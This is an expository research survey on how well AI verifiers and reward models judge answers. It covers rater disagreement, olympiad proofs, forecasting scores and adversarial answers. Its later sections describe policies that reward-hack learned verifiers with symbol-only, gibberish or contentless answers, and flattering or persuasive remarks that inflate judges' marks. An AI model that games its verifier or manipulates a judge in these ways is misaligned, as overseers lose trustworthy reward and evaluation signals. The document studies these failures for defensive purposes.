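In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) used 10,794 comparisons that nobody had filtered for agreement. These came from LMArena, a website where users put a question to two models and vote on the replies. The researchers kept creative and everyday questions that did not call for technical accuracy, and dropped votes that both replies were bad. Users named a winner in 78.8% of the comparisons. Two annotators looked at 50 of them and found both replies acceptable in over 92%.

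Seven reward models predicted the users' choices with 60.0% to 68.7% accuracy. The same models scored between 59.0% and 84.1% on another benchmark that mostly tests correctness, so much of what helps a reward model recognize correct answers did little to help it predict the users' choices. Jia and colleagues describe 70% as a ceiling and note that human labellers in other datasets agree only about 70% to 80% of the time.

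The best of the seven models reached 68.7%, which does not prove a limit because a better model might exceed it. A maximum of 70%, close to that figure, could arise because users split 70–30 on every pair, or because they agree completely on 40% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest. One vote per pair is not enough to distinguish these two cases.

There is some evidence that the missing information is what the user wanted. Jia and colleagues had GPT-4o propose reasons for preferring either reply, such as wanting detail or brevity. The reasons for the winning and losing replies did not form separate groups, so some users rewarded what others marked down. Given the relevant reasons, a small model they trained picked the matching reply about 97% of the time. However, GPT-4o had seen both replies when it wrote the reasons, so the reasons came close to stating the answer. The 97% shows that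 a model can apply a stated criterion, but it is much weaker evidence that real users hold these criteria or could state them in advance.

The choice of criterion can reverse a ranking. Of 12 language models, DeepSeek-R1 ranked first and Claude 3.7 Sonnet last when the criterion was detailed analysis, and they swapped places when it was concise replies. A verifier trained on everyone's pooled votes learns some mixture of the two criteria.

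### What a verifier should predict

A majority label suits some of these situations. A conference must accept or reject each paper, and a website must keep or remove each comment. If an institution decides cases by vote, a verifier should predict the majority verdict. Voting also removes much of the error caused by careless labeling. In HealthBench, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, so a developer who would have accepted one more physician's verdict could reasonably accept the model's.

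A majority-vote label doesn't record how many raters disagreed or why, and with few raters it doesn't reliably show what most experts think. Most HealthBench cases have two graders, so when they disagree there is no majority. If a profession is split 55–45 on a question, a randomly chosen panel of three will vote for the minority view about 43% of the time.

Those who object to majority labels often propose training the verifier to predict the share of raters who would accept an answer. The user can then decide how much dissent is too much. Distributions can help even with a single judge model. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that the mean of a judge's possible verdicts consistently worked better than its single most likely verdict. For example, if a judge gives one answer a 7 with 51% probability and a 3 otherwise,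 the mean is about 5, and that answer should rank below one that always gets a 6. But these probabilities describe the model's uncertainty, which need not match how people are divided.

Measuring a distribution of opinions takes many raters per item. With ten, an estimate of a 55–45 split has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. The distribution also includes raters' mistakes, so a question on which everyone would agree after a careful reading may look like a 90–10 dispute. Someone must also decide whose opinions to include. As the 60–40 example showed, a policy trained on scores based on the distribution may still learn to give only the majority's answer.

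Letting raters mark every verdict they find acceptable records uncertainty that a forced choice hides. Guerdan and colleagues argue that this leaves the decision about doubtful cases to whoever uses the judge, who knows whether a wrongly deleted comment is worse than a toxic one left in place. But an item for which every verdict is acceptable gives no information about a verifier, because the verifier can't get it wrong. Scoring by acceptability would treat the replies in most of the 50 LMArena comparisons that the annotators checked as equally good, although users usually had a favourite. Marking all acceptable verdicts also takes more thought than choosing one, and a tired rater can tick everything.

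Abstention is the most cautious option and makes sense where a wrong verdict does more harm than no verdict. But it gives up useful information when a clear majority exists, and in training it provides no signal about the skipped answers. The verifier must also recognize contested items, which may be difficult. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict which HealthBench cases would split the physicians, using a measure on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Simple features such as length and wording reached 0.58, and numerical representations of the full text did no better than guessing. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a result of 0.78 for predicting disagreement over eye images, so the difficulty depends on the task. If raters had a clearly defined "maybe" option, they would mark the doubtful items themselves, which would at least give the verifier examples to learn from.

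## Studies of answers whose errors are hard to detect

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before one of them found a gap. The proof was a low-signal item, because it was wrong but very hard to tell from a sound proof. It was not a contested item like the advice on blood thinners, since nobody now disputes the gap. Verifiers face the same difficulty with long arguments, problems they could not solve themselves, and forecasts, whose outcomes arrive late and depend partly on chance.

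### Expert labels on olympiad proofs

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested verifiers on mistakes that strong models make unprompted. The researchers took 80 recent problems from ten mathematical olympiads and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write step-by-step solutions. More than three quarters of the samples are open-ended, so a verifier can't pass by recalling a final answer. The researchers kept 200 solutions with 1,860 steps. Mathematicians labelled every step using the official solution as a reference, and marked 42% of the steps wrong. Labelling and three rounds of review took over 500 hours in total. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right but only 4 of its 72 solutions entirely right.

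The labels follow olympiad marking. A step is marked wrong if it is false, relies on a claim without enough justification, or depends on an earlier mistake.

The table shows six of the 29 verifiers, all general models prompted as judges. Pandit and colleagues publish the arithmetic and harmonic means of the two rates. The rates below are calculated from those means, assuming that each model is better at accepting sound steps than at rejecting wrong ones, which is the pattern they describe.

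| Judge | Sound steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% | 0.67 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95% | 62% | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 44% | 0.41 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 10% | 0.09 |

The judges accept similar numbers of sound steps and differ almost entirely in how many wrong steps they accept. The weakest judges accept nearly every step.

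The marking rule could exaggerate this pattern, because it counts a step as wrong even when the step follows validly from a false one. A judge that looks at each step by itself would reasonably accept such a step. But the pattern also appears for whole solutions, where a judge needs to reject only one step. By the same calculation, Llama-3.3-70B accepted about 84% of the flawed solutions.

Trained process verifiers also did badly. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 at finding the first error on ProcessBench, an older set of maths solutions, but 37.3 on this benchmark. Pandit and colleagues describe such scores as below random guessing because they use a baseline of 50, which assumes that a guesser judges half of the flawed solutions correctly. Someone guessing which of nine steps contains the first error would be right much less often.

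Some of the missed errors were omissions. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a general identity but proved it only at a single point. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof into cases and left one out. Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, accepted both. The verifier trained on clinical reasoning also had the most trouble with missing steps.

Longer reasoning helped gpt-oss-120B, raising the harmonic mean of its two rates from 61 at its lowest reasoning setting to 75 at its highest. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick checks by the smaller gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference, as one would expect if the checks all miss the same errors.

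### Difficult problems and strong generators

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, studied what makes an answer hard to verify. They used about 4,400 problems in maths, general knowledge and natural-language reasoning, all with reference answers that the verifiers did not see. Fifteen models, mostly small or medium-sized open ones, both generated and verified answers. The researchers measured a problem's difficulty by the average share of attempts that got it right.

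On harder problems, verifiers rejected more correct answers, but the share of wrong answers they rejected showed no consistent trend. Gupta and Joshi quote false negative rates of 49.0% on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest. Zhou and colleagues suggest that verifiers often work out their own answer and compare it with the one they are checking, so a verifier that gets the problem wrong rejects a correct answer.

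Zhou and colleagues found that the generator's strength mainly affected how well wrong answers were detected. Qwen2.5-72B, checking solutions to mathematical problems without reference answers, rejected 68% of wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Gupta and Joshi cite this result. The study compared generators only on problems that every one of them had got wrong at least once, so the drop is not due to the stronger model failing on different problems. Its examples suggest that weak models contradict themselves, while strong models carry an early mistake through a consistent argument.

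Part of the drop may be due to family resemblance, because Qwen3-32B, unlike the other generator, comes from the same family as the verifier, and *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) finds that verifiers tend to accept solutions that resemble their own. But resemblance does not explain the general pattern, because almost all the verifiers, whatever their family, caught fewer errors by stronger generators.

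Errors in the answer key could also contribute to the fall from 68% to 17%, because answers marked wrong are more often correct when they come from a strong model. But to explain the whole fall, about three quarters of the Qwen3-32B answers marked wrong would have to be correct, which is implausible.

With an FPR of 83%, acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by at most 1.2, even if the verifier accepts every correct answer. For the weaker generator, the limit is about 3.1. The comparison is between two finished models, so it is only indirect evidence about what happens as a single policy improves during training.

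Stronger models are not always much better verifiers. On medium-difficulty problems, verification improved steadily with the verifier's own ability to solve problems. On hard maths problems, the average of the true positive and true negative rates levelled off around 0.65 (a J of about 0.3), and GPT-4o did little better than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. All of these models predate 2026, and the difficulty at which verification levels off presumably rises as models improve.

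### Whether verifying is easier than solving

Many researchers expect verifying an answer to be easier than finding one. Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but one multiplication confirms that 83 × 97 is right. Zhou and colleagues mention factoring as an example of this asymmetry, along with running a program to measure its efficiency. Both examples have a quick and complete test, but a proof in ordinary prose does not. A reader can reject the proof after finding one bad step, but confirming it requires checking every step and looking for cases that the author forgot.

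*When Does Verification Pay Off?* finds that answers to maths and logic problems are easier to verify than answers to factual recall questions. A historical date, for example, comes with no working to check, so the verifier can judge it reliably only if it has learned the date.

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that language models are often less accurate at verifying solutions than at solving the same tasks, across multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems. Models accepted correct solutions more reliably than they rejected wrong ones, and missed small errors in nearly correct solutions. Giving them explicit criteria improved their accuracy.

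Pandit and colleagues found the usual asymmetry when GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judged their own olympiad solutions. On most problems, the share of steps a model judged correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly. This is easy to achieve, because a model that gets 60% of its steps right would also get 60% of its verdicts right by accepting every step. To do better, it only has to reject more wrong steps than correct ones.

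Part of the conflict comes from the proportion of wrong answers in each test. Suppose a model solves 90% of problems and, as a verifier, accepts 95% of correct answers and rejects 60% of wrong ones. On a test where half the answers are wrong, its verdicts are right 77.5% of the time, so verifying looks harder than solving. On its own answers, 90% of which are correct, its verdicts are right 91.5% of the time, so verifying looks slightly easier.

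*UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also compares answering questions with judging answers. On a sample of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, o3 answered 20% correctly, but its verdicts on other models' answers were right 65% of the time. Nie, Liu and colleagues treat this gap as a reason to build validators, which combine several checks by language models without using a reference answer. But random yes-or-no verdicts would be right half the time on average, and rejecting every answer would be right more than half the time if most answers were wrong.

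The published rates imply that 65 of the 500 answers in the main test (13%) were correct, so rejecting every answer would have been 87% accurate. The most precise validator was only 85.4% accurate, but it was still useful because 16 of the 40 answers it accepted were correct, about three times the original share. But it also rejected three quarters of the correct answers.

Nie, Liu and colleagues built the validators for 500 questions that nobody had answered on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Of the models' answers, 144 passed validation. People were able to check 91 of those and found 10 (11%) correct. When the same three-stage procedure was run with o3 on the exam questions, 31% of the answers it passed were correct. At the same error rates, this share would fall to 11% if only about 4% of all the models' answers to the unsolved questions were correct. Many of the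 wrong answers cited references that do not exist, which the validator did not detect.

### A verifier trained on audited proofs

Training on more wrong proofs with reliable labels is one way to improve proof checking. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models write proofs in several ways. One was to fill in the hidden steps of a correct proof, which often left subtle gaps. Three language models then gave a total of five verdicts on each proof, and the researchers kept only proofs with unanimous verdicts. People checked samples from each batch and rejected any batch where they disagreed with the models too often. In the 18 batches that passed, they agreed with 94.3% of the labels on average. With official solutions and some other material added, the training set had 20,904 examples and required less than 100 hours of human checking.

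Training raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model from 71.6% to 76.8% on 238 human-labelled proofs, and that of a 32-billion-parameter model from 72.5% to 82.4%. GPT-5-mini, one of the models that supplied the training labels, scored 74.6%.

After training, the smaller model rejected about 57% of the wrong proofs, up from 44%. These rates and the overall accuracy imply that it accepted about 90% of the correct proofs both before and after training. Training therefore reduced its bias toward acceptance, but the trained model still accepted about 43% of the wrong proofs.

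The labelling method may limit further progress. If an error is subtle enough to make the five verdicts disagree, the proof never enters the training set. If all five verdicts miss the error, the proof enters with the label "correct". Human checks of a few per cent of a batch will catch common labelling errors but probably not rare ones.

The 8-billion-parameter verifier's accuracy fell by almost 19 points, to 58.2%, on a version of the test set rewritten in the style of a maths forum. Accepting every proof would score about 59% if that version has the same share of correct proofs as the original. The rewriting may have damaged some proofs, but such a large drop suggests that the verifier relies partly on how a proof is presented.

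Another verifier, trained from the same starting model on about 3,000 human labels from a different collection, scored 82.0% on that collection's test and 64.6% on Yang and colleagues' test. Yang and colleagues' own 8-billion-parameter verifier scored 75.7% on the first test and 76.8% on the second. Each verifier scored higher than the other on its own project's test, perhaps because the two projects differ in how much justification they require in a proof.

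### Proposing errors and then checking them

In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) set a different goal for the verifier, which is to reject as many invalid solutions as possible while rejecting no more than a small fixed share of the valid ones. This goal suits research, where valid solutions are rare and experts have little time to read candidates. The number of solutions experts must read per valid one is one divided by the verifier's precision. If 1% of candidates are valid and the verifier wrongly rejects 5% of those, rejecting 36% of the invalid candidates leaves experts about 68 solutions to read per valid one, while rejecting 58% leaves about 45.

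The OSVerify method separates finding possible errors from judging them. First, a model divides the solution into smaller and smaller parts and lists possible errors in each, always with the full solution in view. A second model then takes one proposed error at a time and decides whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. It repeats this decision 16 times, and the share of "serious" verdicts is the score for that error. The solution's score is the highest score among its proposed errors, because one serious error is enough to invalidate a proof.

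The table shows the share of invalid solutions that gpt-oss-120B rejects when it rejects at most 5% of the valid ones. The baseline is a vote over 16 judgements of the whole solution. FirstProof-Eval contains research-level problems.

| Method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on whole solutions | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify, second model trained | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

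OSVerify uses more computation than a vote, but on FirstProof-Eval it also did better when both methods had the same budget.

The gains on Putnam100, a set of university competition problems, are the least convincing. Its valid examples are official solutions, while frontier models wrote the invalid ones, so a verifier could score well partly by recognizing who wrote a solution. The second model also trained on other Putnam problems. Models wrote all the solutions in Hard2Verify, where OSVerify still beat the vote by more than 15 points, though the extra training added nothing.

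The researchers also chose the cut-offs for the vote and for OSVerify on the same solutions they used to report the results, so the 5% limit holds for those solutions but might not hold for new ones. For example, if a cut-off rejects none of 50 valid solutions, its true FNR could still be nearly 6%. A laboratory would have to set the cut-off on separate examples, as Nie, Ye and colleagues do in an additional test.

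*When to Trust the Cheap Check* considers how to use a verifier when experts can also review some of its verdicts. The best policy accepts answers that score above one cut-off, rejects those that score below a lower one and sends the rest to the experts. On low-signal items, most scores fall between the two cut-offs, so the verifier saves the experts little work even if its probabilities are accurate.

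### Mistakes in research papers

Nie, Ye and colleagues also ran OSVerify with stronger models on 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI. It found mistakes in all 11, which experts confirmed, but the main conclusions still held after the mistakes were corrected. A verifier that checked only the conclusions would not have rejected any of the preprints. OSVerify can therefore find errors that other checks missed, but the account doesn't give the number of false alarms, so it is unclear how much expert time the search took.

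*To Err Is Human* (2025) measures false alarms directly. Its AI checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers, and researchers confirmed 263 of them, or 83.2%. They classed only 86 as substantive, about a quarter of all the flags. To estimate how much the checker missed, the researchers inserted 90 mistakes into papers. The checker found 60.0% of them overall, with rates of 66.7% for mistakes in formulas and 55.9% for those in the text.

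Researchers usually measure how many errors a reviewer misses by inserting errors into papers, because nobody knows all the mistakes in a real paper. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and Payan, 2025) has 713 such test cases, each with an error that undermines a main claim. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), a reviewer that kept a running summary as it read had a detection rate 10 to 18 percentage points higher than a single prompt for errors in claims, reasoning and experiments. For altered mathematical symbols, the rate rose only from 45.8% to 47.3%. A summary helps when an error conflicts with something many pages earlier, but adds little when all the evidence is in one line.

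Precision is hard to measure on real errors because the list of known errors may be incomplete. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) uses 83 papers with 91 known errors and counts any other flagged error as a false positive. Its case studies suggested that these other flags were very unlikely to be genuine. In *To Err Is Human*, however, people confirmed more than four mistakes per paper on average. Most were minor, and the two studies may set different thresholds for what counts as an error, but precision measured against a list of known errors could still be too low.

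### Forecasts and chance outcomes

Readers can't tell whether a forecast will come true by reading it carefully, the way they can find a mistake in a proof. Suppose one model puts the chance of an interest rate cut by June at 70%, another puts it at 60%, and the true chance is 70%. Learning at the end of June whether the bank cut rates still won't show which forecast was better.

Researchers usually score such forecasts by squared error, also called the Brier score. For a forecast p and an outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, the error is (p − y)². If the bank cuts rates, the errors are 0.09 and 0.16, so the better forecast wins by 0.07. If it does not, they are 0.49 and 0.36, and the better forecast loses by 0.13. Its average advantage is

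0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01.

The advantage on a single event has a standard deviation of 0.2 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.092. Over n independent events, the standard error of the average is 0.092/√n. The expected advantage of 0.01 equals two standard errors when n is about 336. After 20 events, the better forecaster is ahead only 61% of the time, whereas a single answer to a sum can be marked right or wrong using a correct answer key.

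The number of events needed to tell two forecasts apart grows quickly as the forecasts get closer. Telling 70% from 65% takes about 1,340 events. More are needed if the events are related, because five questions about the same central bank meeting provide much less information than five about unrelated subjects.

Outcomes are a noisy signal but not a misleading one. If the true chance is q, the expected squared error of a forecast p is

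(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term is luck, and no forecaster can reduce it. The first term is smallest when p equals q, so with enough events training still rewards the honest probability. Rewarding a model only for being on the right side of 50% would not do this, because forecasts of 51% and 99% would receive the same reward.

Several groups train forecasting models on this principle. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used negative squared error as the reward to train a 14-billion-parameter model. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports that one 14-billion-parameter model trained with this kind of reward matched the accuracy of larger frontier models and gave better-calibrated probabilities. According to the survey, this comparison suggests but does not establish that a good reward can make up for a model's smaller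 size.

The other terms in the reward must also leave the best forecast unchanged. *AlphaBet* (2026) adds a penalty for badly formatted answers and proves that this doesn't change the best policy, as long as valid answers aren't penalized.

These methods train the forecaster, using the outcome as the reward. A learned verifier that judged forecasts before the outcome was known would need the same large number of events to learn which forecasts are better, and researchers would need as many again to test it. In *FutureWorld* (2026), an agent trained on real events for eight days, and the researchers tested each day's version on the same 500 questions. If the events were independent and resembled the interest rate example, 500 questions would be enough to detect an improvement of ten percentage points on every forecast, but not an improvement of five points.

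## Tests with answers written to mislead the verifier

Some answers are misleading on purpose, like the false proof that 2 = 1, whereas the mistakes in the olympiad solutions and research papers were unintentional. To test verifiers on deliberately misleading answers, researchers either write them or train a policy on a verifier's scores until it produces them. Some of these answers contain no solution, while others give detailed, plausible reasons for a false conclusion.

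### Answers with no solution in them

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) wrote 13 kinds of misleading answer to each of 471 maths problems. The verifiers also saw the reference answer, so they only had to notice that the misleading answer did not match it. The table shows how often six verifiers accepted four of these kinds of answer. The first three are general models prompted as judges, the next two are specially trained generative verifiers, and the sixth, xVerify, is discriminative.

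| Verifier | Symbols only | Gibberish | Opening that vouches for the answer | Added explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.7% | 9.8% | 30.2% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 23.6% | 20.8% | 21.7% | 25.5% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 29.5% | 10.6% | 35.0% | 27.6% |
| General-Verifier | 5.9% | 18.1% | 22.1% | 28.5% |
| xVerify-3B | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

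Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 1.2% of the misleading answers on average, so Huang and colleagues' conclusion that all generative verifiers are highly vulnerable is too strong. But the model's low rates may not hold elsewhere. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that it accepted answers with no content about half of the time on a set of general questions, even when it was given the reference answer. The paper's proposed defence is to add 20,000 opening sentences from model-written solutions, labelled "incorrect", to a verifier's training data, which reduced such acceptances to almost zero.

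Huang and colleagues give two possible reasons why xVerify did so much better than most generative verifiers. A generative verifier writes a check before its verdict, and misleading text can steer what it writes. Training only on verdicts may also teach a discriminative verifier to ignore irrelevant wording. Both reasons are plausible, but the test can't confirm them, because xVerify was the only discriminative family included and was trained on different data from the other verifiers. A cleaner experiment would train the same starting model twice on the same labels, once with written checks and once without.

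Writing out a check also helps a verifier catch ordinary mistakes. In the streaming problem, for example, only the generative verifier caught the overlooked word. A developer who switches to a discriminative verifier because it is harder to mislead may therefore miss more of these mistakes.

### A policy that found the weakness during training

R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B is the model in the row above it after further training to check answers. This training improved the model on the usual measures. On difficult cases that a rule-based checker had rejected, its precision rose from 68% to 73% and the share of correct answers it accepted rose from 49% to 62%.

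Huang and colleagues then used the learned verifier to train a 7-billion-parameter policy on maths problems. Fixed rules checked each answer first, and the verifier judged only the answers that the rules rejected. After about 450 steps the reward rose sharply, but GPT-4o, which independently graded a sample of the policy's answers, judged fewer and fewer of them correct. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol or with long meaningless text. Even at its best, before the collapse, it averaged 55.6% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for a policy trained with the rules alone.

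The original model, without the further training, worked better as a verifier. The policy trained with it averaged 57.3% and did not learn to exploit it, although the model had accepted 23.6% of the symbol-only answers in the fixed test, close to the trained version's 29.5%. The gibberish results are even more puzzling, because the further training had halved the acceptance rate for gibberish, yet the policy still used it to exploit the trained version.

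These averages may be the wrong measure, because an average over many answers of the same kind doesn't show whether the verifier nearly always accepts one particular answer. Only such an answer would help a policy whose honest answers are right half of the time; a trick that works 30% of the time would not. Huang and colleagues suggest another explanation, that their policy was too weak to find the original model's weaknesses. If so, a stronger policy might exploit that model too.

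The same trained verifier also failed in general science. The reward and GPT-4o's grades diverged after about 200 steps. On a set of graduate-level questions, the policy scored 36.4% before training, 35.9% after training with this verifier, and 41.4% after training with the rules alone.

With xVerify-3B, the reward stayed within 0.004 of the reward based on GPT-4o's grades throughout training. This is only weak support for discriminative verifiers, although Huang and colleagues take it as direct support. The original model and General-Verifier are both generative, and both produced better policies than the rules alone. Only one of the three generative verifiers failed badly, which is too few cases to blame the failure on having the verifier write out its check.

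### Wrong solutions in good style

A process verifier has no reference answer to compare with, so it must judge the reasoning itself. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested whether two maths process verifiers respond to the logic of a solution or only to its style. They used GPT-4o to alter solutions from ProcessBench. Some edits changed only the wording, and others broke the link between the question and the reasoning. The table shows the average change in the verifiers' scores, which run from 0 to 1.

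| Change | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Longer wording | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unsupported assumption added | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Restyling made almost no difference, as it should. Detection of broken logic was uneven, but it is hard to tell which verifier misses what because the paper's text and table conflict. According to the text, Skywork reliably penalizes an unrelated question and Qwen largely fails to, but the averages in the table fall more for Qwen. Some of the alterations also may not be real errors. One example adds the assumption that two numbers are greater than 20, which need not affect the rest of the solution, and removing the question does not make a correct solution wrong.

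Tiwari and colleagues conclude that such verifiers detect fluency and do not verify reasoning, but their own results contradict the strong form of this claim. When they changed the numbers in the question and left the solution as it was, the scores fell by 0.85 and 0.45. A verifier that measured only fluency would have given the unchanged solution the same score. The verifiers may have used a shallow cue, such as whether the numbers match, but that is still a cue about correctness.

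The training runs are stronger evidence of a problem. *Reward Under Attack* trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter policy with two different verifiers on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition. With a small Skywork verifier, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 and accuracy peaked at 3–4%, or about one problem in 30. With the Qwen verifier, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The paper's abstract combines these two runs when it reports policies with rewards above 0.9 and accuracy below 4%.

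The policy's accuracy started near zero in the Skywork run, so it had few correct answers to learn from on these problems, and even with a perfect verifier it might have improved little. The runs are good evidence that the reward can rise without any improvement in accuracy, but they provide little evidence of how much the same verifiers would harm a policy that could already solve many of the problems.

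Tiwari and colleagues then tried to measure how much of the Skywork reward came from style. On new problems, the average reward was 0.246 before training and 0.641 after it. When they reworded the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics, the reward fell to 0.472. Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. Accuracy did not rise comparably, so the other 57% presumably reflects features that rewording preserves, such as how elaborate the solution is.

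Under the Qwen verifier, the policy learned to write a single introductory sentence with no mathematics. A solution that makes no claims has no false step to lower its score, so this failure has little to do with fluency. The verifier checked each step for errors but didn't check whether the steps led to an answer. Verifiers of clinical reasoning and olympiad proofs had similar difficulty with omissions. Requiring a final answer would prevent this failure, but perhaps not a slightly longer solution that also avoids saying anything false.

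### Persuasive remarks in faulty solutions

Some wrong solutions include remarks addressed to the judge. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write faulty solutions to problems from six maths benchmarks and asked 14 judges to mark them from 0 to 5. They then added seven kinds of remark, such as flattery, appeals to pity or claims of expert approval, and had the judges mark the solutions again.

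In detailed results for four judges on the six benchmarks, appeals to reciprocity raised the average mark in 23 of 24 cases. Appeals to consistency with the judge's earlier decisions raised it in 22 cases and had the largest effect, adding 3.55% on average where they raised it. Appeals to pity raised it in seven cases and often lowered it.

The increases are small. The largest in the abstract is 8%, when GPT-3.5-turbo's average mark on one benchmark rose from 3.88 to 4.19. The marks before any persuasion are more worrying, since Qwen2.5-72B gave the faulty solutions between 2.62 and 3.64 out of 5, depending on the benchmark. Partial credit may explain some of this, but if 3 were a passing mark, many of these solutions would pass without any flattery.

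### Accepting more or discriminating less

Hwang and colleagues used only faulty solutions in the main experiment, so a higher mark could mean that the remarks make the judge worse at telling correct solutions from faulty ones, or that they make it more generous to every solution. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates these two effects.

Suppose that a judge forms an impression of how good each answer looks and accepts every answer above a cut-off. Right answers make a better impression on average, but the two groups overlap. If the impressions in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the distance between the centres of the curves, called d′, measures how well the judge discriminates. A second number, c, measures how strict its cut-off is. With z as the function that converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve,

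d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected)

c = ½ [z(share of wrong answers rejected) + z(share of right answers rejected)].

A lower c means that the judge accepts more. In this invented example, persuasive remarks change a judge in one of two ways:

| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 20% | 1.7 | 0 |
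| Accepts more | 60% | 8% | 1.7 | −0.6 |
| Discriminates less | 60% | 40% | 0.5 | 0 |

The false positive rate doubles from 20% to 40% in both cases, so testing the judge only on wrong answers would not show which had happened. If the judge has only become more willing to accept answers, it has moved along its ROC curve, and a stricter cut-off would restore its old performance. No cut-off would do so if the judge has become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, because it has then moved to a lower curve.

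### Plausible explanations for wrong answers

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026; not the team that derived the corrections for noisy rewards) made this distinction for judges that check answers about images. The researchers used 180 questions about medical images, charts and other pictures, each with a candidate answer from GPT-5.4 mini. Of these answers, 96 were wrong and 84 were right. Fourteen judges saw the image and the answer but no reference answer. The researchers kept the answers fixed and changed only the accompanying explanations. The table gives averages over the judges.

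| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Explanations made the judges accept more answers of both kinds without clearly changing how well they discriminated between them. The averages in the first two rows give a d′ of 0.54 without an explanation and 0.61 with a plain justification, while c falls from −0.46 to −0.84. The researchers also calculated both measures for each judge. On average, c fell by 0.39 to 0.45, while d′ changed by 0.04 to 0.09, too little to distinguish from zero.

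Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, because the judges accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones. In best-of-N, raising every candidate's score equally would not change which one is chosen. The higher acceptance rate does matter if only some candidates come with an explanation, or if the judge supplies the training reward. In training, a policy could get more reward by adding explanations to right and wrong answers alike, as with the stock phrase in the earlier example.

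The judges did respond to the content of the explanations. Generic text that did not support the answer made them slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from another question made them much stricter. But an ordinary justification misled them as much as a persuasive one. Cai and colleagues compared 41 persuasion techniques and found no correlation between how persuasive the text sounded and how much it weakened the judges' rejection of wrong answers. A filter for flattery or emotional appeals would therefore miss most of the problem.

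Knowing the answer only partly protected the judges from being misled. On a separate set of easy questions, they answered 93.2% correctly themselves. They rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers that came without an explanation and 77% of those that came with a persuasive one. On the main set, two recent models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, went against the trend and rejected somewhat more wrong answers when these came with explanations.

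The average loss is mostly a loss of strictness, and instructing judges to decide conservatively helped on average, but the effect depended on the judge. Gemma 3-12B's rejection rate for wrong answers rose by 22.7 percentage points, while InternVL3.5-8B's fell by one point.

### Whether justifications help readers catch errors

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, asked whether the justifications that models ordinarily write help a reader judge the answer. They first recorded whether a rater judged each answer correctly without its justification, then split the cases into four groups by whether the answer was right and whether the rater's first verdict was right. Their measure is the rater's accuracy with the justification, averaged over the four groups with equal weight. Random guessing scores 0.5, and so does accepting every answer, even if 90% of the answers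 are right.

Across seven models and five benchmarks, the more accurate models tended to score lower, mainly because they did worse on wrong answers. After the first stage of fine-tuning Tulu3.1-8B, seeing a justification led raters to reject 71.7% of the wrong grade-school maths answers they had accepted without one. This fell to 60.2% after the next stage, which trains the model on preferences between pairs of responses. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes the reasoning behind wrong answers look more convincing.

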